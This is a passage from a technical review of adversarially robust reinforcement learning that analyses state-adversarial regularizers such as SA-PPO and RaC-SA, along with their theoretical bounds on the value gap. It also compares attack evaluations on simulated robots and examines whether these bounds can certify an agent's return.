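One option is therefore to reuse that attack's noisy gradient search, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$ during SA-PPO training. (The update rule in the paper's appendix subtracts the gradient, which would minimize the divergence; the search has to add it.) The search may stop at a local maximum, so the divergence it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Training can then reduce the penalty while missing a worse observation elsewhere in $B(s)$.

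Convex relaxation gives a penalty at least as large as the true maximum, so any error is on the safe side. A neural network alternates between linear steps, which are easy to bound, and nonlinear steps, which are not. The relaxation replaces each nonlinear step with a simple region that contains every value the step can produce. This gives a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate of the mean action over all of $B(s)$. The penalty uses the limit farther from $\mu_s$ in each coordinate.

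These bounds are guaranteed to hold, but they can be loose. Suppose that an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, two neurons both compute $\max(0,x)$, and the network outputs their difference. The output is always 0. Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, tracks only the range of each neuron, which is 0 to 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1. A tighter method encloses each neuron between the lines $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$. The $x$ terms cancel when one neuron is subtracted from the other, which tightens the output bounds to −0.5 and 0.5.

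Zhang and colleagues combine intervals with a linear method of this kind, because training on intervals alone is often unstable. Minimizing the upper limit guarantees only that the original penalty is no larger than that limit, although they say it guarantees that the original penalty is minimized. On Atari games, training took about 15 hours without a penalty, 40 hours with a gradient search and 50 hours with convex relaxation.

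### The SA-PPO training loop

Each iteration of SA-PPO has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for 2,048 steps without an attack, and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Fit a value network to the observed returns, and use it to estimate the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ of each recorded action.
3. For each recorded state $s_i$, estimate or bound the largest KL divergence within $B(s_i)$.
4. Update the policy by gradient steps on small batches, going through the data ten times. Because the policy changes during these updates, recompute the divergence for each batch.
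5. Enlarge $B(s)$. Its radius starts at zero, grows to its full size over the first three quarters of training, and then stays fixed.

The policy update in step 4 maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_i\hat{A}_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,0.8,1.2)\hat{A}_i\bigr)-\kappa\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s_i)}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s_i)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The clip removes the incentive to push this ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2, which keeps updates small. The published algorithm minimizes the reward part plus the penalty, so its reward part has the wrong sign.

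During training, SA-PPO uses false observations only to compute the penalty. The agent never acts on them, so SA-PPO needs no extra steps in the environment.

### The penalties for DDPG and DQN

DDPG outputs a single action, so SA-DDPG penalizes the largest distance that the action can move:

$$\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(s)-\pi(\hat{s})\rVert_2.$$

This follows the theorem more closely than the SA-PPO penalty does. The total variation between two Gaussian policies with standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most 0.40 times the distance between their means divided by $\sigma$, so the bound and the penalty shrink in proportion. The bound still requires noise in the agent's actions, which Zhang and colleagues say a developer can add after training. They choose $\kappa$ between 0.1 and 3 for the two simplest tasks and between 30 and 1,000 for the others.

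For DQN, total variation is either 0 or 1 and gives training no gradient to follow. SA-DQN therefore works with the network's estimated action-values $Q$, which change gradually:

$$\kappa\sum_s\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*)\bigr],\;-c\Bigr\}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the agent prefers on the true observation, and $c$ is a small positive margin. The inner maximum is positive when some false observation makes another action look better. The penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ throughout $B(s)$. If we add $c$ to a state's term and divide by $c$, the result is never below the total variation. So, up to scale and an added constant, this penalty is also a valid upper bound when convex relaxation supplies the inner maximum.

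### The analogy with trust-region methods

Zhang and colleagues defend the sum over sampled states by citing trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that an update improves the return by at least its estimated gain minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. Using that constant as a penalty weight would have made the updates tiny, so they limited the divergence instead. Enforcing the limit in every state was impractical, so they limited the average divergence, which performed about as well in their experiments. Two years later Achiam and colleagues proved a bound that uses the average, much as Andam and colleagues later did for the SA regularizer.

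TRPO's precedent supports averaging over states but not dropping the square root. TRPO bounds only the error in the estimated gain, and that bound is proportional to the square of the total variation, so it can be written using KL divergence without a square root. The bound on the value gap is proportional to the total variation itself, so writing it using KL divergence requires the square root.

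Mistakes are also harder to detect in SA-PPO than in TRPO. A bad TRPO update lowers the return in the next batch of data, and later updates can correct it. SA-PPO collects its data without attacks, so a policy can remain vulnerable throughout training without any drop in return.

Research on trust regions also gives reason to doubt fixed weights. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) reports that a fixed penalty weight was not enough to reproduce TRPO's steady improvement, because the right weight varies between problems and during training. *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* (2023) adjusts the weight during training to keep the largest KL divergence, rather than the average, near a chosen limit. It estimates this maximum from small batches, so it doesn't control states outside the data either.

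### Ordinary smoothness as an explanation

A simpler account of why the SA regularizer works is that it makes the policy smooth, so that similar observations lead to similar actions. Researchers had used smoothness penalties on image classifiers for years. One NeurIPS reviewer called the SA regularizer "exactly the same regularizer" as virtual adversarial training, which penalizes the largest KL divergence between a classifier's outputs on an input and on nearby inputs. Two other reviewers also read the SA regularizer as a smoothness penalty.

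Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, but they argue that the earlier penalties come from quite different settings and that the theory of the SA-MDP justifies their own penalty for reinforcement learning.

The two accounts are compatible, because the penalty is a smoothness penalty and the theorem explains why smoothness limits the loss of return even when errors accumulate over many steps. But the theorem applies equally to any method that makes the divergence small, so it gives no reason to prefer KL divergence without the root, a particular $\kappa$ or a particular search. It also doesn't predict that the penalty would improve the return without an attack, as it did on Humanoid. A smoothness penalty might well do that by making learning easier.

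The theorem therefore motivates SA-PPO but doesn't justify its details. It holds for the finished policy however that policy was trained, so a developer can measure the policy's divergence after training and apply the bound.

Smoothing a policy also doesn't make it account for long-term reward, and the theorem doesn't remove this limit. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, describe an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog the wide bridge is the better choice, but a penalty on changes in action doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake on either bridge. They attribute the SA regularizer's weakness against stronger attacks to this neglect of long-term reward. They still add it to several of their own agents, whose training does account for long-term reward.

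### Bounds that contain the RADIAL and WocaR-RL objectives

Andam and colleagues wanted to explain why adding the SA regularizer to two other methods improves them. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains on a pessimistic version of the PPO objective. For each recorded action that is better than average, it uses the lowest probability that any observation in $B(s)$ could give the action, and for each worse one it uses the highest. Andam and colleagues show that, without clipping, this amounts to raising the average advantage of the attacked policy's actions. The same average is the first term of their bound that partly accounts for the direction of a change,

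$$\text{value gap} \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_\pi(s,a)\bigr] + \frac{2\gamma\max|A_\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\delta,$$

where the expectation is over the unattacked agent's states and the attacked agent's actions. RADIAL reduces the first term and the SA regularizer reduces the second, which gives a reason to combine them.

The bound isn't necessarily tighter than the original, because the largest advantage can grow with the horizon. In the two-state environment with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the largest absolute advantage is 4. The bound's two terms are 0.8 and 1.6, so the bound is 2.4. The corrected SA bound is 0.8, and the true gap is 0.727.

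WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, favours actions that keep a high value when the agent is under attack at every later step. Let $A_{\text{wc}}$ be the advantage under those conditions. The corresponding bound is

$$\text{value gap} \le 2\alpha\bar\delta - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\bigr],$$

with the expectation over the unattacked agent's states and actions. By the performance difference lemma, the subtracted term is exactly the value gap. The inequality therefore amounts to "gap ≤ $2\alpha\bar\delta$ − gap", which is the average-state bound multiplied by 2 and rearranged. It adds no information, and so explains little about why the combination works.

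Another theorem in the same paper gives a better explanation, a lower bound on how much an update improves the return under attack. The bound rises with the average of the old policy's $A_{\text{wc}}$ over the new policy's actions, which WocaR-RL increases. It falls as the update gets larger and as the new policy diverges more within $B(s)$, and the SA regularizer reduces this divergence.

### RaC: the bound as a constraint

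Andam and colleagues also replace the fixed weight with a learned one. Their methods, called RaC for "Robustness as a Constraint", maximize the return subject to a limit on the damage from attacks. RaC-SA requires the upper bound on the value gap to stay below a fraction $\eta$ of the current return, with $\eta$ set to 10%, 20% or 50%. If $C$ is the bound and $\Delta$ the allowed loss, the policy is updated to increase the return minus $\lambda C$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ then changes to

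$$\max\{0,\;\lambda+\nu(C-\Delta)\},$$

where $\nu$ is a learning rate. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once it complies. Training with a fixed $\kappa$ is the special case in which the multiplier never changes.

RaC-Radial uses the RADIAL bound in the same way. RaC-Mono instead requires each update to improve the return under attack, as measured by the lower limit from the previous theorem. Even an unchanged policy normally fails this test, because without an update the limit equals the current value gap minus an upper bound on that gap, which is normally negative.

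RaC-SA is closer to the theorem than SA-PPO in one respect, because it keeps the square root of the average KL divergence. In other respects it departs from the theory:

- It omits the term $2\alpha\bar u$ for the change between successive policies and relies on PPO's clipping to keep updates small. Andam and colleagues prove that the value gap can then exceed the allowed loss by up to this term, which even for a small update can be larger than the trivial ceiling.
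- It replaces $R_{\max}$ with the largest reward in the current data. An attack could lead the agent to states with larger penalties that the data don't contain.
- It rescales the gradient of $C$ to the same length as the gradient of the return. This cancels $\alpha$ from the policy update, so the constant affects training only through the multiplier.
- It caps the multiplier at a value between 0.05 and 1, so a persistent violation cannot raise the weight indefinitely.

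The cap matters because the constraint is so strict. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, a policy with the highest possible value of 100 may lose at most 20 at $\eta = 20\%$. The average divergence must therefore be at most 0.001, which for a Gaussian policy allows the mean action to move by only about 0.002 standard deviations. If the divergence is 0.05 instead, $C$ is 1,000, and a single multiplier update with a learning rate of 0.001 adds 0.98 to $\lambda$. If the policy stays this far above the limit, the multiplier soon reaches its cap, and RaC-SA then trains with a fixed weight again. The choice of $\eta$ affected the results in the RaC-SA experiments, which suggests that the multiplier doesn't always stay at the cap.

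## Returns under attack and the cost in clean return

Researchers can't run the strongest adversary against a simulated robot, but they can run many weaker ones. The return an agent loses to any allowed attack $\nu$ is a lower limit on the value gap, and the corrected theorem gives an upper limit:

$$V_\pi(s)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\;\le\;V_\pi(s)-\min_{\nu'}V_{\pi\circ\nu'}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

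An attack that lowers an agent's score shows that the agent is vulnerable, but an agent that withstands one attack may still fail under a stronger one. One of the SA-PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues trained on Hopper scored 3,704 without an attack and 3,698 under a "critic" attack, which searches for false observations to which the agent's value network assigns low values. That attack is weak because an agent may still act well on an observation with a low value. A combination of the RS and MAD attacks reduced the same agent's score to 1,224.

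Published scores are also only estimates of these limits. They average the total undiscounted reward over a finite number of episodes, whereas the theorem concerns the expected discounted return.

### The results from 2020

Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and SA-PPO agents with the same settings apart from the penalty, then ran five attacks on each agent for 50 episodes. The table shows the clean return, meaning the score without an attack, and the lowest average score under any of the five attacks.

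| Robot | Training method | Clean return | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 733 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO, gradient search | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | 914 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO, gradient search | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 884 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO, gradient search | 6,624 | 6,074 |
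| Humanoid | SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 6,401 | 4,690 |

On Humanoid, PPO lost 83% of its return under attack, while SA-PPO with gradient search lost only 8%. Gradient search also earned a higher return than convex relaxation under the strongest attack on all three robots, even though it can underestimate the penalty. Training the agent on attacked observations instead worked poorly. When the critic attack was active in half of the training steps, the Hopper agent scored only 174 even without an attack.

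PPO's results vary a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and SA-PPO agents at least 15 times each per robot. Under the strongest attack, the median return and both quartiles were higher for SA-PPO than for PPO. The advantage therefore did not come from one unusually good training run, although it held only against the attacks available in 2020.

Two stronger attacks appeared in 2021. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural-network adversary, SA-RL, and Sun and colleagues introduced PA-AD, which learns which way to push the policy's actions. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) added both to the older attacks in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* and reported the median of 17 trained agents per method. Their SA-PPO agents on Walker2d scored 4,875 without an attack, 2,775 under RS and 997 under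 PA-AD, so a test with only the 2020 attacks would have overestimated the worst-case return almost threefold.

### Testing with 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, with 2,328 attackers for each training method and robot. Earlier studies had used about 30, 50 or 216. The attackers were 432 versions of RS, 600 of SA-RL and 1,296 of PA-AD, covering 776 combinations of settings, each trained with three random seeds. Every attacker played 1,000 episodes. The attacks alone took about 33,000 processor-hours for eight training methods on three robots.

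The table gives the clean return followed by the lowest score under any of the three kinds of attack. Both are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
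| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the SA regularizer to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raised the worst score on every robot. SA-PPO, which uses the regularizer alone, was unreliable and lost 93% of its return under attack on Walker2d. RaC-SA, which adjusts the penalty weight during training, did far better than SA-PPO on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Hopper, however, its clean return was 36% lower than SA-PPO's, and its worst score was no better.

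No single attack was always the strongest. RaC-Mono on Walker2d scored 2,667 under RS and 3,108 under SA-RL, but 1,603 under PA-AD. On HalfCheetah, the RS attack from 2020 lowered RaC-SA's score the most. An evaluation that leaves out any of these attacks can miss the worst score.

A published score under attack is an upper limit on the worst-case return, and how close it is depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for stronger attacks. For SA-PPO on Hopper, the studies from 2020, 2025 and 2026 found similar worst scores of 1,224, 1,286 and 1,129. On Walker2d, the worst score fell from 2,076 to 997 and then to 401. Stronger attacks may not explain the whole decline, because each study trained its own agents.

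The way Andam and colleagues selected their agents may have contributed. They first kept the agents with good clean returns, then discarded those that did poorly against 40 RS attackers. They ran the full set of attacks on the rest and reported the best agent for each method. The first step may have removed SA-PPO agents with lower clean returns but better worst-case returns. The last step biases every method's reported score upward, because it picks the best agent using the same attacks that produce the score.

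RaC-SA learns the penalty weight instead of requiring it to be tuned, but it adds another setting to tune, the fraction of the return that it allows an attack to remove. The reported agents use 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d, the values that scored best under RS on each robot. Raising the fraction from 10% to 50% on Walker2d lowers the score under RS from 4,858 to 1,679.

The table gives little information about how much a method's results vary between training runs, because Andam and colleagues trained with three random seeds but reported only one agent per method and robot. Their standard deviations measure the spread between that agent's episodes. These results are enough to compare two particular agents, but the 55-point difference between SA-PPO and RaC-SA on Hopper doesn't show that either method is better.

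Returns can vary widely between episodes. The SA-PPO agent's worst score on Walker2d is 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097, so some episodes must have gone well. For example, if 80% of episodes returned 400 and the rest 5,600, the interquartile mean would be 400 and the standard deviation 2,080, but the ordinary mean would be 1,440. The value gap is defined by the ordinary mean, so the interquartile mean can exaggerate it for such an agent.

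### Small gaps and low returns

The worst-case return is the clean return minus the value gap, so an agent with a small gap can still do poorly under attack if its clean return is low. On HalfCheetah, the strongest attack cut the RADIAL agent's return by only 26 points and the RADIAL + SA agent's by 658. The RADIAL + SA agent still scored higher under attack (4,614 vs. 4,028) because its clean return was much higher.

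At the extreme, a policy that ignores its observations, like the coin-flipping policy in the three-state ring, has a gap of zero whatever it earns. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, prove this for random observation noise and describe larger sets of policies that also lose nothing. One contains every policy whose action probabilities stay the same after averaging over the noise. Another contains policies whose actions change under the noise, but only to equally good ones.

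They conclude that robustness does not justify an unlimited drop in clean return, and propose setting the limit in advance. Their method considers only policies whose clean return is within a chosen distance of the best possible, and looks for the one that loses the least return to noise. RaC-SA does the reverse, limiting that loss and maximizing the clean return.

Reporting the loss as a percentage can hide the same problem. Li, Lv and colleagues measure robustness as the relative drop from the clean return. On the Ant robot, the return of one of their agents drops by less than 4%, from 1,709 to 1,648, and that of another drops by 44%, from 5,024 to 2,825. The second agent is far less robust by this measure, but its return is higher than the first agent's even under the strongest attack they tried.

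### The dispute over clean return

In the three-state ring, protecting a policy from attack always lowers its clean return. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that such trade-offs are rare and that the ordinary optimal policy is normally also the best policy under attack.

Their proof assumes a closed and bounded continuous state space, a finite number of actions, and a restricted adversary. When the true state is $s$, the adversary may show only observations with the same best action:

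$$B^*(s)=\Bigl\{\hat{s}\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat{s},a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\Bigr\},$$

where $Q^*$ gives the action-values of the optimal policy without an attack.

On any observation in $B^*(s)$, the optimal policy takes an action that is also best in $s$, so the attack does not lower its return. Any other policy under attack acts like some policy in the ordinary MDP, where no policy has a higher return than the optimal one. The optimal policy is therefore also the best under attack, from every starting state.

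In the ring, this restriction would let the adversary make the agent confuse $S_2$ with $S_3$, which is harmless, but not confuse either with $S_1$. It would also rule out the one-cell shifts that send an optimal agent into a trap in the gridworld of Zhang and colleagues (2021). The dispute is therefore largely about whether excluding such attacks is reasonable.

Li, Zhang and colleagues defend the restriction by proving that it matters only near states where two actions tie for best or $Q^*$ jumps. They estimate that these states occupy a total volume of order $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of state coordinates. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $d = 2$, that would be about 0.25% of a unit square.

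This estimate is too low for most problems with more than one coordinate. It fits ties at isolated points, but ties usually form a boundary between regions with different best actions, and the volume near a boundary is proportional to $\epsilon$. If the left and right halves of the square require different actions, 10% of the states lie within 0.05 of the dividing line. The share can grow with the number of coordinates, because an attack can shift all of them at once. In a 17-dimensional unit cube where the best action depends on whether the coordinates add up to more than 8.5, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.05$ can move the observation across the boundary for about half of the states.

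An agent may also spend much of its time near a boundary. In pole balancing, the best direction to push changes when the pole is close to upright, which is where a good agent keeps it. If actions are continuous, as on the simulated robots, almost any change in the state changes the best action slightly, so the restriction would exclude most attacks, including many harmless ones.

If the optimal policy is robust, something else must make ordinary agents vulnerable. Li, Zhang and colleagues point to training methods that minimize an average error. They construct an example in which the estimated action-values have a tiny average error and lead to wrong actions in only a small share of states, but those states are so scattered that the adversary can reach one from almost any state. Making the largest error small prevents this. On four Atari games, agents trained this way scored about the same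 with and without a ten-step gradient attack. This supports the idea for those games, although a stronger attack might still lower the agents' scores.

Li, Lv and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that theory, accept the restricted model but find a large loss of clean return in practice. Compared with ordinary PPO, worst-case training, which tries to maximize the return under the strongest adversary, reduced the clean return by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. The table gives the clean return and the worst score under six attacks.

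| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Worst-case training | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

They attribute the lower clean return to the search for a good policy. Training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small change helps. The strongest adversary greatly lowers the score of vulnerable policies, which can keep training from moving from a robust but poor policy to a better one. In a problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a low value. Their proof that worst-case training converges to such a stopping point assumes smooth gradients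 and a well-behaved problem for the adversary, conditions that neural networks may not meet.

BAR-PPO, the paper's own method, combines the ordinary PPO objective with training against the observations that change the policy most, which the MAD attack also uses, instead of those that lower the return most. It achieves higher returns than worst-case training on all four robots, both with and without attacks, so most of the loss in clean return from worst-case training was avoidable.

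That doesn't show that robustness never lowers clean return. BAR-PPO's clean return is 4% below PPO's on HalfCheetah and 7% below on Ant. Where a robust method beats PPO, as SA-PPO does on Hopper, the penalty may have made learning easier, since PPO doesn't find the optimal policy either. The robots also have continuous actions, which the theory doesn't cover.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, also consider worst-case objectives too conservative. They say regularized policies have the opposite weakness, because attacks succeed less often but those that succeed still do serious damage. Their method estimates which true states could have produced an observation, and trades off expected return against the loss an attack would cause.

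The way an agent chooses actions after training can also reduce its clean return. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, studied agents that track every possible true state consistent with their history and choose the action with the best worst-case value over that set. In two gridworlds and a pole-balancing task, most of the robustness came from using this rule at test time, and training with it added little. The rule could also make the agent too cautious when nobody was attacking it.

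Memory can also reduce the conflict between robustness and return, because past observations and actions help rule out some of the possible true states. In the gridworld where the memoryless optimal policy fails, Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed a policy with memory that withstands the same adversary.

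## Whether the bound can certify a return

Testing with attacks gives only an upper limit on an agent's worst-case return, whereas a certificate gives a lower limit that no allowed attack can push the return below. In principle, subtracting the corrected bound, $2R_{\max}\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, from the policy's value on true observations gives such a lower limit.

The guarantee holds only if the constant is valid and the limit on divergence is proven for every state that matters. Convex relaxation can prove such limits, at least for one state at a time, whereas a gradient search can miss the worst observation. The guarantee is useful only if the bound is also below the trivial ceiling, which depends largely on how small the proven limits are.

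### A calculation for Hopper

Zhang and colleagues did not apply their theorem to the agents they trained, but the figures they published for Hopper are enough to apply it. At their discount factor of 0.99, the linear bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below 0.01. For a Gaussian policy, this means the mean action can move by at most 0.025 standard deviations of the action noise.

This is a severe requirement for a robot that has to react to its sensors. Hopper has 11 sensor readings, scaled by their usual variation, and the attack may shift each one by up to 0.075 standard deviations. If the policy meets the requirement and responds roughly linearly, shifting every reading by a full standard deviation could move the mean action by at most a third of the noise level. The robot's movements would be mostly random, and it probably could not keep its balance.

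A bound just below the ceiling guarantees almost nothing, so a useful certificate needs an even smaller divergence. The SA-PPO agent that scored 3,704 over 1,000 steps without an attack earned about 3.7 per step. The table generously assumes that rewards always lie between 0 and 3.7, so that the agent already earns the maximum. It gives the largest $\delta$ that allows each guarantee, using the linear bound in the first row and the coupling bound in the others. The mean shifts are in standard deviations of the action noise.

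| Guarantee | $\delta$ for the discounted return | Mean shift | $\delta$ for the 1,000-step score | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound below the ceiling | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Half of the return | 0.0099 | 0.025 | 0.0016 | 0.004 |
| 90% of the return | 0.0011 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

The last two columns matter because papers report undiscounted scores, which a certificate for the discounted return barely constrains. If an attack makes the robot fall at step 500, the robot loses half of its score but only 0.7% of its discounted return. If it falls at step 100, it loses 90% of its score and 37% of its discounted return. A developer could therefore certify 99% of the discounted return for a robot that always falls halfway through the episode.

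### The divergence of trained agents

Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation to compute upper limits on the KL divergence of their trained agents. The formula for Gaussian policies converts these into limits on total variation, slightly lower than those from Pinsker's inequality. The last two columns compare the resulting bounds with the trivial ceiling at $\gamma = 0.99$.

| SA-PPO agent | Limit on KL divergence | Limit on total variation | Linear bound ÷ ceiling | Coupling bound ÷ ceiling |
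|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.123 | 0.196 | 19.6 | 0.961 |
| Walker2d | 0.098 | 0.175 | 17.5 | 0.955 |
| Humanoid | 3.53 | 0.816 | 81.6 | 0.998 |

The linear bound is vacuous for all three agents. The coupling bound can't exceed the ceiling, but on Hopper it guarantees only about 15 of the agent's 3,704 points. At a divergence of 0.196, the agent could take a different action about once every five steps, so the bound counts the reward from only about the first four steps and treats all later reward as lost. Under the strongest attack in the same paper, the agent scored 1,224 points. The bound based on KL divergence has a smaller horizon factor but is also vacuous on Hopper, at about 2.5 times the ceiling.

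The SA regularizer greatly reduced the limits. For ordinary PPO agents, the limit on KL divergence is 32 on Hopper and Walker2d and 925,140 on Humanoid, so the limits on total variation are practically 1. A larger penalty weight would reduce the SA-PPO limits further, but Zhang and colleagues note that this lowers performance.

The true divergences may be smaller than these limits. The figures for SA-PPO come from interval bound propagation, the loosest of the usual relaxations, and a tighter method might lower them. On Hopper, the limit on the mean shift would have to fall by a factor of about 20 just to bring the linear bound down to the ceiling. The MAD attack could help show how far the limits could fall, since any KL divergence it reaches is a lower limit on the true maximum, but the paper reports only the agents' scores under that attack.

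The limits don't even match the order of the agents' losses in tests. The Humanoid agent has by far the largest limit, but it lost 27% of its return under the strongest of the 2020 attacks, while the Hopper agent lost 67%.

Deterministic policies have a similar problem. For the SA-DDPG agent on Hopper, relaxation shows that an attack can move the action by at most 0.050 on average, where each motor command runs from −1 to 1. To bring the total variation below 0.01, a developer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 2, the full width of the command range. On the pole-balancing task, this limit is 0.787, yet the agent kept its full score of 1,000 under all five attacks.

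Zhang and colleagues write that certifying a reward is impossible for most tasks because the environment's dynamics and rewards are too complex. Their own theorem avoids this problem by assuming the worst about the environment, so it can turn limits on the policy's divergence into a guaranteed return even for a robot whose dynamics nobody has modelled. However, the guarantee is almost useless at the divergences found in real agents.

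### Whether RaC-SA met its constraint

RaC-SA trains under a limit on the bound itself, so one might expect its agents to have small enough divergences. For the Walker2d agent with a clean return near its maximum, meeting the 10% tolerance requires an average total variation of at most 0.0005. That is 350 times smaller than what relaxation could guarantee for SA-PPO on the same robot.

Andam and colleagues don't report the value of the constraint at any point in training, so their paper doesn't show whether any agent satisfied it. Because the multiplier is capped, training can continue indefinitely with the constraint violated.

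The attack scores suggest that at least two of the three agents violated the constraint. The Hopper agent lost 53% of its return with a tolerance of 20%, and the Walker2d agent lost 33% with a tolerance of 10%. The HalfCheetah agent lost only 4% with a tolerance of 50%, but a small measured loss doesn't show that the bound was small. Even the two large losses are not conclusive, because the scores are undiscounted totals for deterministic policies, while the constraint applies to the discounted return of stochastic ones.

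Reporting the constraint's value would require no extra computation, since the training program already calculates it after every batch of data. An agent that satisfied the constraint would be close to having a certified return. The remaining gaps would be sampling error, the unknown true reward limits and the omitted term for the latest policy update.

### One limit for all states

The relaxation figures cover only states that the agents visited. Pedley and colleagues cover every state at once with a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that moving the observation by a distance $x$ never moves the network's output by more than $Lx$. Their argument has four steps:

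1. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The most that a matrix can stretch any distance is its spectral norm, so the product of these norms, together with the Lipschitz constants of the nonlinear functions, is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.
2. They replace each spectral norm with a larger number that is easy to compute from the sizes of the weights. One option is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The other is the square root of the largest column sum times the largest row sum, ignoring signs. They use whichever is smaller, and call the resulting product $\tilde{L}$.
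3. An attack of size $\epsilon$ can then move the mean action by at most $\tilde{L}\epsilon$, so for a Gaussian policy with noise level $\sigma$ the total variation is at most $0.40\,\tilde{L}\epsilon/\sigma$ in every state.
4. Multiplying by the constant from Theorem 5 gives a limit on the value gap.

Pruning sets some weights to zero. This can't increase either number in step 2, so it can't increase the final bound. Pedley and colleagues conclude that pruning never makes a policy less robust, but they prove only that it never raises this upper bound. The true gap can still grow, as long as it stays within the bound.

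A network with two hidden neurons shows the difference. Both neurons compute $\max(0,x)$ from the observation $x$, and the mean action is the first minus the second. The mean action is always 0, so an attack can't affect the policy, and the value gap is zero. Here $\tilde{L}$ is 2. Pruning the second neuron's output weight reduces $\tilde{L}$ to 1.41, which lowers the bound, but the mean action becomes $\max(0,x)$, which an attack can change.

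In some of their own experiments, pruning widened the measured gap between the clean return and the return under attack. For each pruning method, they report the level of pruning that best balances the two returns. On Walker2d, removing the 70% of weights with the smallest magnitudes multiplied the clean return by 1.33 and the return under the worst attack by 1.09. The clean return was already larger, so the gap grew. With another method on the same robot, the clean return rose by 20% while the return under attack fell by 6%. In most of the other cases, pruning raised the return under attack, by up to 66%. Pruning may well be useful, but the theorem doesn't explain its effect on the true gap.

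The bound is far too loose to certify a return. Suppose $\tilde{L}$ is 10, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.075. The limit on total variation is then about 0.6, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound on the value gap is 60 times the ceiling. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the noise level that Pedley and colleagues use, the limit on total variation is 3, although total variation can never exceed 1, and the bound on the value gap is about 300 times the ceiling.

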